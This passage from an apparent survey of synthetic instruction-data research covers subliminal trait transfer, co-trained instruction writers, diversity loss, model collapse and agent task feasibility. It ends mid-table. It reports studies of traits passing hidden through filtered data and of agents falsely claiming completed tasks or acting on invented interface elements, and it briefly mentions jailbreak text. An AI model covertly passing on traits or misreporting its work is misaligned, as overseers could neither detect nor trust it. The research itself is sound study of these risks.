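A careful reader with enough time could find most wrong answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect that no reader could find, which they called *subliminal learning*. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates data that has nothing to do with the trait, and a student trained on that data acquires it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. It has four steps:

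1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, which is standing text placed before a conversation, instructing it to love a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers train a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the prompt about the animal.
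4. They put 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to the student, 100 times each, and count the responses that name the animal.

When the animal was a wolf, Qwen2.5-7B named it in 8.9% of responses before training and in up to 50.4% after training with its default system prompt. The figure reached 97.9% when the system prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing. Other animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer. The effect has appeared with program code and written reasoning as well as numbers, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Both code and written reasoning are common in instruction data.

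Cloud and colleagues found that transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their theoretical explanation relies on the shared starting point, and a simplified version is short. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that produced the trait. Write $J$ for the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the model's output for some input. The two outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

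$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This no longer holds if the student has a different base model, because its $J$ then differs from the teacher's.

In the animal experiment, the teacher has a special prompt instead of changed weights, but Blank and colleagues found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. The student learns a similar vector. When the teacher generated the numbers with this vector removed from its activations, almost nothing transferred.

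Later work has made the condition less strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of naming the animal, among those students |
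|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but in these experiments the effect was usually much weaker without one.

Researchers disagree about the other conditions. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). With the wolf, it also largely disappeared when they tested the student without the system prompt used in training, falling from 50.4% to 12.9%. But Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers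 destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. In Pythia, however, random numbers that matched only the teacher's frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the effect.

Filtering the text for mentions of a trait is clearly not enough to stop a teacher model from passing it to a student. In the original Self-Instruct, GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so the teacher had few traits to pass on that the student lacked. Transfer is more worrying when a developer gives a model extra training, has it write data, and then trains the base version of the same model on that data. Yu and colleagues did this when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions and answers written by Qwen3-4B. Alpaca's teacher and student came from different companies, so this kind of transfer should be much weaker there. Most of the evidence so far concerns harmless preferences, and the strength of the effect varies greatly with the trait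 and the training settings.

### Training the writer and the follower together

In most of the methods so far, the instructions stay fixed while the model learns from them. Ren, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system in *SEIF* that trains the instruction writer along with the model that follows the instructions. It uses no stored answers. Both models start as copies of the same instruction-tuned model, and two further copies act as a filter and a judge:

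- The *Instructor* takes a simple instruction and adds constraints.
- The *Filter* rejects instructions that are invalid or contradict themselves.
- The *Follower* writes a response.
- The *Judger* decides whether the response satisfies each constraint.

If an instruction $x$ has $K$ constraints, and $s_k$ is 1 when response $y$ satisfies constraint $k$ and 0 otherwise, the Follower's reward is the share it satisfies:

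$$R_F = A(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

The Instructor's reward is $R_I = 1 - A(x, y)$ if the Filter accepts the instruction, and 0 if not. Suppose the Instructor expands "Suggest a dinner recipe" by requiring a numbered list, fewer than 100 words, no dairy and a closing question. If the response breaks only the word limit, the Follower gets 0.75 and the Instructor gets 0.25.

Each round first trains the Instructor with GRPO while the Follower stays fixed. The trained Instructor then writes new instructions, and GRPO trains the Follower on them. Copies of the updated Follower serve as the Filter and Judger in the next round. Ren and colleagues started with 5,120 instructions, some of them from Self-Instruct, and ran three rounds. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tests of following instructions with constraints.

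| Training | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 73.9 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.2 | 46.0 | 55.7 |
| SEIF with a fixed Instructor | 75.9 | 48.0 | 56.1 |
| SEIF without the Filter | 75.4 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
| SEIF | 78.6 | 51.0 | 59.0 |

Training the Instructor accounts for more than half of the gain on each test. Four other models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, also improved on all three tests. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same on average.

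Without the Filter, the Instructor could earn reward by writing impossible tasks, such as an instruction that requires both fewer than 50 words and more than 60, because the Follower would always fail at least one constraint. On 400 examples labeled by people, the Filter was right about 80% of the time and the Judger about 73%. Both were often wrong, but the rewards were evidently accurate enough on average for the Follower to improve.

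The gains nearly stopped after the third round, with IFEval scores of 78.8 in the fourth and 78.6 in the fifth. Training longer in the later rounds lowered the score. The 78.6 in the table came from three passes through the data in the first round and one in each later round, whereas three passes in every round gave 75.8. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the later instructions. Repeated training on a model's own outputs can also make those outputs less varied.

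## Loss of diversity

Generated data loses variety in three ways. A single model repeats the same ideas across many separate prompts. Different models also tend to give similar responses, so adding a second model increases variety less than one might expect. And when each new model is trained on the previous one's output, rare kinds of text disappear over the generations. These effects need different remedies. For example, deleting near-duplicates reduces repetition but can't add a kind of task that no model proposed.

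### The arithmetic of rare tasks

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 requests is about adapting a knitting pattern to thicker yarn. Self-Instruct produced about 52,000 instructions. Even if GPT-3 proposed every kind of task exactly as often as people need it, the expected number of such instructions and the probability of getting none would be

$$52{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.52, \qquad \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{52{,}000} \approx e^{-0.52} \approx 0.59.$$

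One missing kind of task matters little, but many may be missing. If 10,000 kinds each made up 1 in 100,000 requests, together they would account for 10% of all requests, and about 5,900 of them would be absent from the dataset. A 95% chance of including any particular kind would require about 300,000 instructions, or 3 million if the model proposed that kind at only a tenth of its real rate.

A tuned model may still be able to do a task that is missing from its instruction data, such as writing a knitting pattern, because it may have seen examples in pretraining. The loss of diversity is more serious when the model needs examples of the task in its instruction data, or when later models learn only from the generated data.

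### Measuring variety

Wang and colleagues counted verbs and their objects, which shows whether a few phrasings dominate. However, "write an essay about school safety" and "write an essay about Napoleon" both count as "write" and "essay". Two wordings of the same request also count as different, as they do with ROUGE-L.

Another common measure, *Distinct-n*, is the number of different $n$-word sequences in a dataset divided by the total number of $n$-word sequences. "Write a poem about rain" and "write a poem about snow" together contain eight two-word sequences, five of them different, so Distinct-2 is 5/8, or 0.63. Garbled text can score well because its word sequences are unusual. The score also tends to fall as a dataset grows and common phrases recur, so it is only useful for comparing datasets of similar size.

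Average distance between embeddings partly reflects differences in meaning, but it can miss differences that other measures detect. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human and model answers to questions from the same collection. On a word-overlap measure where 100 is the most varied, the human answers scored 89 and the generated ones about 80. The average embedding distance was 0.97 for the human answers and 0.95 for the generated ones. This second gap is probably so small because the questions largely determine what the answers are about. An average over a whole dataset also barely changes when a rare kind of task disappears.

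A more direct check is to compare the dataset with what people ask. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sorted 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat into 17 overlapping categories. Of these requests, 58% asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming, and a model that labelled the requests suggested 314 further categories. A developer could use such a list to find gaps in a dataset. But a dataset can include every category and still be narrow within each one, and the WildChat requests in the study were all short, in English and sent to one chatbot.

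Coverage is easier to measure when the data has a fixed structure, because the possible combinations of attributes can be listed. Open-ended instructions have no such list. *CircuitSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of rare attribute combinations appeared in generated descriptions of facts. Llama-3.1-8B covered 15.2%, while a system that chose valid combinations before a model wrote the text covered 52.1%.

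### Repetition across prompts

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, tested the simplest way of generating data in bulk. They had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini generate 200 batches of five ideas, using the same prompt each time and not showing it its earlier answers. They call the resulting repetition *cross-batch mode collapse*. To measure it, they counted an idea from the last 50 batches as a repeat if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of any idea from the first 50.

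By this measure, repeats made up 4% of late ideas for sustainable packaging, 8.4% of creative writing prompts, and 34% of exam questions in biology and computer science. Each figure comes from one run, and three packaging runs averaged 5.6%. The figures also depend heavily on the embedding model, and the packaging figure was 0.8% with a different one.

Self-Instruct, with its changing prompts and its check for near-duplicates, should suffer less from this than Unnatural Instructions, which reused five fixed prompts.

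Dynamic Context Evolution adds three things to the basic procedure:

- The model estimates how likely another model would be to have the same idea, and the program discards ideas with an estimate of 10% or more.
- The program stores the embeddings of accepted ideas and rejects any new idea with a cosine above 0.85 to one of them.
- Each batch gets a new prompt, which lists recent ideas and overcrowded subjects to avoid. It also includes one of four strategies, such as reversing an assumption or borrowing from another industry.

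Late repeats fell to zero in all three subjects, but this was partly guaranteed, because the filter and the measure use the same cut-off. The rejection rates are better evidence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the similarity filter rejected 30.1% of ideas when the prompt stayed the same and 11.0% when it changed, so changing the prompt led the model to different ideas.

Strict filtering can leave too little data. Lingo and Chhajer trained a small model to sort exam questions by category. The 0.85 cut-off left only 54 training examples, and the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 12.7%. A cut-off of 0.90 left 164 examples, and the score was 44.9%. With 355 unfiltered examples the score was 83.8%, but that figure is probably inflated because the test questions came from the same repetitive set, so some were likely near-copies of training questions.

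### Similarity between models

Using several models may add only limited variety, because different models can give similar answers to the same request. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. Within a single model, the average similarity between responses to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2, but this is only a rough reference, since any two answers to the same request share a subject.

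When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Sampling settings designed for variety helped only a little, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

This study tested models' answers, not instructions written by models. But "write a new task" is also an open-ended request, so models asked to invent tasks will probably converge on similar ones too.

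To find the stage of training where the similarity between responses begins, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran the same 100 requests on versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 saved at different stages. Responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later preference training and reinforcement learning made them only a little more similar.

To find out whether the fine-tuning data was responsible, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA's data and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The tuned model still had favorite comparisons for most of the five topics they tested, although none of these comparisons appeared in the 30 metaphors. They then added one new metaphor per topic to the training data. When the new metaphor used the model's favorite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of later responses.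 When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 1% to 12%. A metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and 48% of the responses still compared time to a river. The model picked up an unusual metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies of it.

Base models also tended to produce the same metaphors under certain prompts. Given only the start of a sentence about time, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced varied comparisons. When the prompt began with a cheerful assistant's greeting, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Under the same prompt, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases, respectively. Adding three familiar metaphors to the prompt also made the responses less varied.

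Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences from pretraining but doesn't introduce new ones. Their evidence is limited to metaphors on five topics and one fine-tuned model, and the repeated-copy test shows that training data can introduce a new preference if it is repeated enough. Still, their findings suggest that using a base model to write instructions, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't by itself prevent the loss of diversity. Wang and colleagues' prompts also begin with a list of examples, one of the conditions that narrowed the metaphors. Less conventional examples reduced the narrowing somewhat, which is a reason to choose unusual seed tasks.

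### One source of answers or several

Similar models may still produce better training data together than any one of them alone. Schaffelder and Gatt took about 15,000 questions that people had written and answered, and created one dataset with answers from a single Llama model and another with answers from four models of similar size. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B separately on each dataset and on the human answers.

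The main measure was *perplexity*, which is $\exp(\mathcal{L}/T)$ for a text of $T$ tokens with loss $\mathcal{L}$. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. The table shows how predictable the tuned models' answers were to the original model. The generated training answers came from models in the same size group as the one being tuned.

| Answers used for fine-tuning | Perplexity, 8B | Perplexity, 70B |
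|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one model's answers made the outputs more predictable, and training on four models' answers made them less so, but neither came close to human data. Perplexity alone doesn't show whether the extra variety is useful, since strange text is also hard to predict. But the models trained on four sources were better at predicting human-written answers than those trained on one. The number of sources had little effect on how much the outputs varied in meaning.

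The single source was always a Llama model, like the student, so the benefit may come from using other model families rather than several sources. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effects of other differences between them.

The choice of source also affected safety. Even harmless fine-tuning data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and here both human and generated data did so. Models trained on human answers often gave harmful responses of poor quality, while those trained on generated answers still wrote well, which makes a harmful response more usable. When the researchers added jailbreak text (wording meant to get around refusals) to harmful requests, about 39% of responses across the four versions of the 8B model were both harmful and well written. The version trained on one small model's answers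 produced 36% of these, compared with the 25% expected if all four had been equally risky.

With the 70B model, the effect of using several sources depended on their size. Dangerous responses became more common as the models behind the four-source data got larger, but with a single source they became less common as the source model went from small to medium. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that several large models may refuse in conflicting ways, so the student learns no consistent policy. A Llama model graded both harm and quality, so the safety results are less certain than the perplexity results.

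### Training on the output of earlier models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model learns from text the previous model wrote. They define *model collapse* as a process in which generated data pollutes the next generation's training data. Early in the process, models lose information about rare cases. Later, their outputs resemble the original data very little and vary much less.

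Rare kinds of text can disappear even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Suppose each model generates $M$ samples to train the next. A kind of text with a probability below $1/M$ will appear less than once on average. If it doesn't appear at all, the next model can't learn it, and no later model will produce it. These losses accumulate, and after enough generations only one kind of text remains.

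The knitting task has a 59% chance of being absent from the first dataset of 52,000 instructions. If it appears once, each instruction in the next dataset has a 1 in 52,000 chance of being that task, so the task has a 37% chance of disappearing then. Across all possible counts, the chance that it has disappeared rises to 72% after two datasets and 85% after five.

Real models make mistakes, which add to this. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model over successive generations, training each on the previous generation's continuations of Wikipedia text. Performance on real text got worse, and the outputs clustered around text the original model rated most probable. A growing number were odd passages that the original model would never have produced. The researchers generated the training text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably sped up the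 narrowing. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual setup for studying model collapse is unrealistic because it discards the old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short stories, generated a new set of stories, and trained new models from scratch. Test loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to everything collected so far.

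Their mathematical explanation uses a simple linear model. Each round of generation adds random errors, and the next model partly learns them. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount to the squared error. If data accumulates, the $i$-th batch is only $1/i$ of the total, so its errors shift the model by about $1/i$ as much and add only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. Relative to the error of the first model, the total is then about

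$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

Generating more data each round isn't enough. If the datasets grow at the same rate but contain only the latest model's output, each round adds $1/i$, and that sum grows without bound.

| Training data for each new model | Error of 10th model | Error of 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output, fixed size | 10 | 100 |
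| Latest output, growing size | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.5 | 1.6 |

One limit of the experiments is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories. In a similar test with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the models stopped generating minor details such as glasses. Keeping the original data also preserves only what it contained, so if the first 52,000 instructions have no knitting task, accumulation won't add one.

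*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. Researchers disagree partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the error stays bounded, but a model with bounded error can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

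These results matter mainly for what happens after the first round of Self-Instruct. The original method trained GPT-3 once and included human-written tasks in every prompt. The risk grows when developers repeatedly train models on data from earlier models without adding anything new.

### Steering generation toward failures

Even if keeping the original data prevents a severe decline, each round of generated data may add little. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. The model improved at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, but got worse at some of its weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. A model that mostly writes the kinds of problems it already solves well would produce this pattern.

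Their method, KITE, deliberately generates problems of the kinds that the model gets wrong. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model labels every training question with the skills it requires, and a statistical method from educational testing estimates which skills the trained model lacks. If the model can solve problems about money but fails those that also need algebra, algebra is the likely weakness.
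2. The model writes new questions about its weak skills. To make them less predictable, the program multiplies each token's probability by $r^\alpha$, where $r$ is the token's rank, and rescales the results. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the fourth most likely token gains a factor of two relative to the first.
3. The model answers each question several times, and the program measures how much the plausible answers differ in meaning. It keeps questions in the middle of the range, since a question with complete agreement offers little to learn and one with extreme disagreement may be too hard.
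4. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, checks the answers and puts them in a standard form. The researchers then train a new copy of the starting model on all the data so far, including the original human data.

The table gives average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge after five rounds. The "human data" column shows accuracy after training on the original data alone.

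| Model | Before training | Human data | With Self-Instruct data | With KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

Adding Self-Instruct data to the human data gave worse results than using the human data alone, while adding KITE data gave slightly better ones. The ranking was the same for two other models. KITE's diagnosis of weak skills mattered most. Without it, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 45.2 to 43.2, below the model's starting score. In a longer run with a smaller Llama model, scores were still rising after nine rounds, but each gain was smaller than the last.

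The gains over human data are only about a point, and they depend partly on distillation, since a stronger model verifies the answers. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the diagnosis after training with KITE, so the higher averages are not direct evidence that the weak skills recovered.

### When more variety hurts

More diverse synthetic data isn't always better. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated datasets at seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long documents and completing short stories. They trained models of 124 million to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on real examples.

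In the main experiment, more diversity generally lowered the loss, but real data always did better, even for stories, where some generated datasets were more diverse than the real one by Distinct-5. The generated stories differed from real ones in length and content, and the difference tended to grow with diversity. A standard measure of the distance between the two distributions rose from 2.45 for the least diverse set to 3.02 for the most diverse. Much of the added variety was therefore not useful for the test.

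The harm was clearer in some further experiments on question answering. The smallest model got worse as its training data became more diverse, probably because it already struggled with long documents. A 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then declined. Zhu and colleagues also gradually added generated examples to about 2,200 real ones. This helped at first, and the less diverse data helped the 1-billion-parameter model more, but that model's performance declined once about 80% of the examples were generated.

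The researchers conclude that moderately diverse data helps when real examples are scarce and the generated data resembles them. Their results don't establish a best level of diversity, because the most diverse stories were also the least like real ones. They do show why a diversity score should be paired with a check of how well the data matches the target task. Adding chess problems and sonnets to a dataset for a customer service assistant would raise its diversity score, but the dataset would still lack examples of the complaints that customers seldom make.

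## What changes when an instruction refers to an environment

A grader can judge most of the answers described so far by reading them or comparing them with a stored result. That isn't enough for a task in an *environment*, which is something outside the model that has a state, changes when the model acts on it, and returns observations. Examples include a shop's order system, a website, a code repository and a simulated kitchen. Whether an instruction makes sense in an environment depends on facts that the instruction doesn't contain.

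### A small shop database

Suppose a shop keeps one table of items and one of orders.

| Item | Price | In stock |
|---|---|---|
| Blue mug | $12 | 3 |
| Red mug | $12 | 0 |
| Lamp | $40 | 5 |

| Order | Customer | Item | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana | Blue mug | delivered |
| 102 | Ben | Lamp | shipped |
| 103 | Ana | Lamp | pending |
| 104 | Ana | Blue mug | pending |

Four terms describe how a model works with these tables:

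- The *state* $s$ is everything in both tables at one moment.
- An *action* $a$ is a call to one of the shop's tools. Some tools only look things up. Others cancel a pending order, return a delivered one, or buy an item that is in stock.
- An *observation* $o$ is whatever the tool returns, such as a list of Ana's orders or an error message.
- A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. Canceling order 103 changes its status and raises the stock of lamps to 6. Trying to cancel order 102 produces an error and leaves the tables as they were, because that order has shipped.

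*WebArena* (2023), a set of working websites for testing models, defines its environment by the same four parts. In *τ-bench* (2024), which is closer to the shop, an *agent* (a model that chooses actions) serves simulated customers of a store or an airline and can read or change the database only through tools. Such an environment is *partially observable*, because the agent never sees the whole state at once. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark with a similar setup, explicitly counts tool errors as observations. For example, an agent may first learn from an error that an order has shipped.

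The training target is now a *trajectory*, the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. For an instruction $x$ and an attempt with $n$ actions, the supervised loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid x, o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t).$$

This is the earlier loss with actions in place of the answer. The environment produces the observations, so they serve only as context.

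Given the instruction "Cancel Ana's lamp order", one agent looks up Ana's orders and cancels order 103. Another first tries to cancel order 102, gets an error, looks up the orders and then cancels 103. Both leave the tables in the same state, so both complete the task. A third agent replies "I've canceled the lamp order" without calling any tool. Its reply may match the first agent's word for word, but order 103 is still pending. The starting state matters too, because the first agent's actions will no longer work once the shop has shipped order 103.

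*τ-bench* therefore judges an attempt mainly by the final state of the database. In one of its tasks, the agent can look up anything, but the only change it must make to the database is to return a particular item from one order and refund it to a particular card. Its messages to the customer must also include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Checking the messages matters most for questions such as "How much is the lamp?", where a correct attempt leaves the database unchanged.

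### Four requirements for a usable task

To carry out an instruction, an agent has to find the things it refers to, have some way of acting on them, and know which outcome the user wants. The developer then has to find out whether the agent succeeded. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, and let $G_x(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ satisfies instruction $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. A usable task then meets four requirements:

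1. **The things named exist.** Every name or description in $x$ matches something in $s_0$.
2. **Some available actions reach the goal.** At least one sequence of actions leads from $s_0$ to a state $s_n$ with $G_x(s_n) = 1$.
3. **The instruction contains enough information.** Together with what the agent can look up or ask, it settles what $G_x$ is.
4. **Someone can check the result.** A person or program can work out $G_x(s_n)$ from what the environment records.

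The following instructions are all fluent, and each fails one of the requirements in the shop above.

| Requirement | Instruction | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Things exist | Return Ana's green teapot. | The shop has no teapots, and Ana never ordered one. |
| Actions reach the goal | Cancel Ben's lamp order. | The order has shipped, and the tool cancels only pending orders. |
| Enough information | Cancel Ana's pending order. | Ana has two pending orders, and the customer is not there to ask. |
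| Someone can check | Buy Ben the item he would enjoy most. | The tables show purchases but not enjoyment. |

The second instruction differs only in the customer's name from "Cancel Ana's lamp order", which works. A word filter like the Self-Instruct rule against images can't separate the two, because what matters is whether a condition on the action is met. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) builds such conditions into its websites as preconditions, so an action runs only if its precondition holds in the current state.

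An infeasible instruction can still be good training data if the stored response is right, for example if the agent tells the user that Ben's lamp has already shipped. It does harm when the stored trajectory ends in a false claim of success. In reinforcement learning, an impossible task mostly wastes computing time, because every attempt fails and GRPO gets no training signal from attempts with equal rewards. But if the verifier accepts a false claim of success, training makes such claims more likely.

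Small error rates add up quickly. "Cancel Ana's lamp order and buy her a red mug instead" depends on three references: a customer, an order and an item. If each is valid with an independent probability of 0.8, all three are valid with probability

$$0.8^3 = 0.512.$$

If instructions each contain three references to an environment, and each reference is independently valid 80% of the time, nearly half of the instructions would fail because of invalid references alone. For 90% to pass, each reference would have to be valid about 96.5% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a generator that misrepresents a shop will probably get several details wrong at once. At the same 80% rate, the share of fully valid instructions could be anywhere from 40%, if the errors never coincide, to 80%, if they always do. The details that Evol-Instruct adds can introduce more references that may be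 invalid. With five independent references instead of three, the share of fully valid instructions falls from 51% to 33%.

### What the text cannot settle

A language model generates instructions that are likely given its prompt, so the environment's current state can't affect them if the prompt doesn't describe it. Suppose two copies of the shop differ only in that Ben's lamp order, order 102, has shipped in one and is pending in the other. A text-only generator is equally likely to write "Cancel Ben's lamp order" for both, although the instruction works only where the order is pending.

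Generating more instructions doesn't solve this. Out of 10,000 instructions with three references each, the calculation above gives about 5,100 with valid references and 4,900 without. A larger sample has the same proportions and still doesn't show which instructions have valid references.

A judge that reads only the text has the same problem. Suppose an instruction is feasible in a fraction $q$ of the states that the shop might be in. The judge must give the same verdict in all of them, so the best it can do is to be right with probability

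$$\max(q, 1-q).$$

If lamp orders are still pending 70% of the time, the best policy is to accept every request to cancel one, which is wrong 30% of the time. A larger judge might estimate $q$ more accurately, and a majority vote might make its verdict more consistent, but neither can bring the error rate below 30%.

Models can recognize some infeasible tasks from the text alone. Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, tested whether models could identify tasks of a kind that no text-only model without tools can do, such as changing a tire or booking a flight. GPT-4 rated its confidence that each task was feasible, and in about 97% of pairs of one feasible and one infeasible task, it rated the feasible one higher. But for an agent with a booking tool, feasibility depends on whether the particular flight has seats, which the wording of the instruction doesn't show.

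Putting the state in the prompt is a remedy that works easily with seven rows of data, but a real store has far more data, much of it may be private, and it changes as people place orders. *WebFactory* (2026) avoids these difficulties by using fully observable websites. It extracts a map of each site's pages, actions and data, and generates tasks from that map, which prevents tasks that refer to missing pages, unavailable information or impossible actions.

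### How well models recognize what is feasible

Several studies have tested how agents deal with limits that the instruction doesn't mention. These studies matter for data generation because agents that overlook such limits will produce faulty trajectories, and the same models may also be poor at filtering out infeasible tasks.

In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in simulated rooms described in text. Agents have to explore to find objects and learn their properties. To clean a table, an agent must first pick up a cleaning tool, and an object may be too heavy for one agent to lift. The accompanying table gives the range of success rates for ten of the stronger models.

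| What the task requires | Example | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Following a direct command | Place cup 1 on table 1. | 85.2–96.6 |
| Finding a tool | Clean the table. | 73.4–89.9 |
| Comparing properties | Move the heaviest cup. | 41.9–77.8 |
| Realizing that it takes two agents | Move the dining table to the storage room. | 77.5–92.5 |
| Combining tools, limits and teamwork | Cooperatively repair the malfunctioning television. | 32.0–53.0 |

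The paper mainly compares 85–96% success when the instruction specifies the action with 29–53% when feasibility depends on facts the instruction doesn't mention. The second range covers only the hardest category, and its lower end comes from an older model that is not one of the ten models. Strong models usually cope with a single unstated limit, but success drops sharply when several requirements combine. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did almost as well on tasks where the agents had to work out that they should cooperate (91.0%) as on tasks that told them to (92.5%).

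More information about the state did not always help. When Qwen2.5-72B received a complete description of the rooms, its success rate on tasks requiring tools rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, because it no longer had to search. Its success rate at recognizing the need for a partner fell from 65.4% to 42.5%, apparently because irrelevant details obscured the relevant ones. A task generator that receives a whole database might miss relevant details in the same way.

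Training on successful trajectories also improved a model's ability to follow direct commands much more than its ability to recognize when it needed a partner. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,346 examples taken from a larger model's best attempts. Its success rate rose from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on tasks where the need for a partner was unstated.

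The GroundAct tasks all have solutions, but in *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied household tasks that don't. They gave models a task and a list of the objects in a scene, and had them write a formal goal for a robot. In one condition, they replaced the scene with an unrelated one that had none of the required objects, so the right response was to write no goal. In a simulated home, the share of objects in GPT-4o's goals that did not exist rose from 1.0% with the normal scene to 36.8% with the wrong one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 2.1% to 14.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, at 6.0% with the wrong scene.

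Checking that every object exists would not catch all of these failures. Asked to turn on a washing machine when only a bathroom and shower were available, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up, then set the goal of picking up some clothes. These goals meet the first two requirements, but they are not what the user wanted.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, found similar behavior in agents that use websites and other software. They saved moments when an agent had enough evidence to see that its goal was unachievable, for instance because a form lacked the field the user wanted filled in, and had models choose the next action. Depending on the model, 35% to 65% of the responses involved acting on something invented, such as a button that wasn't there. Another model judged the responses and agreed with people about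 76% of the time, so the figures are approximate. They also don't show how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers chose moments that were likely to cause it.

More recent models have the same problem, but some of it comes from how developers prompt them. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave agents screenshots with instructions that conflicted with the screen, such as clicking a red button when all the buttons were blue, and instructions that made no sense by themselves, such as clicking "delete" to save a file. The table shows how often each model correctly stopped, first with the ordinary prompt and then with one that told it to check feasibility.

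| Model | Conflict within the text (%) | Conflict with the screen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
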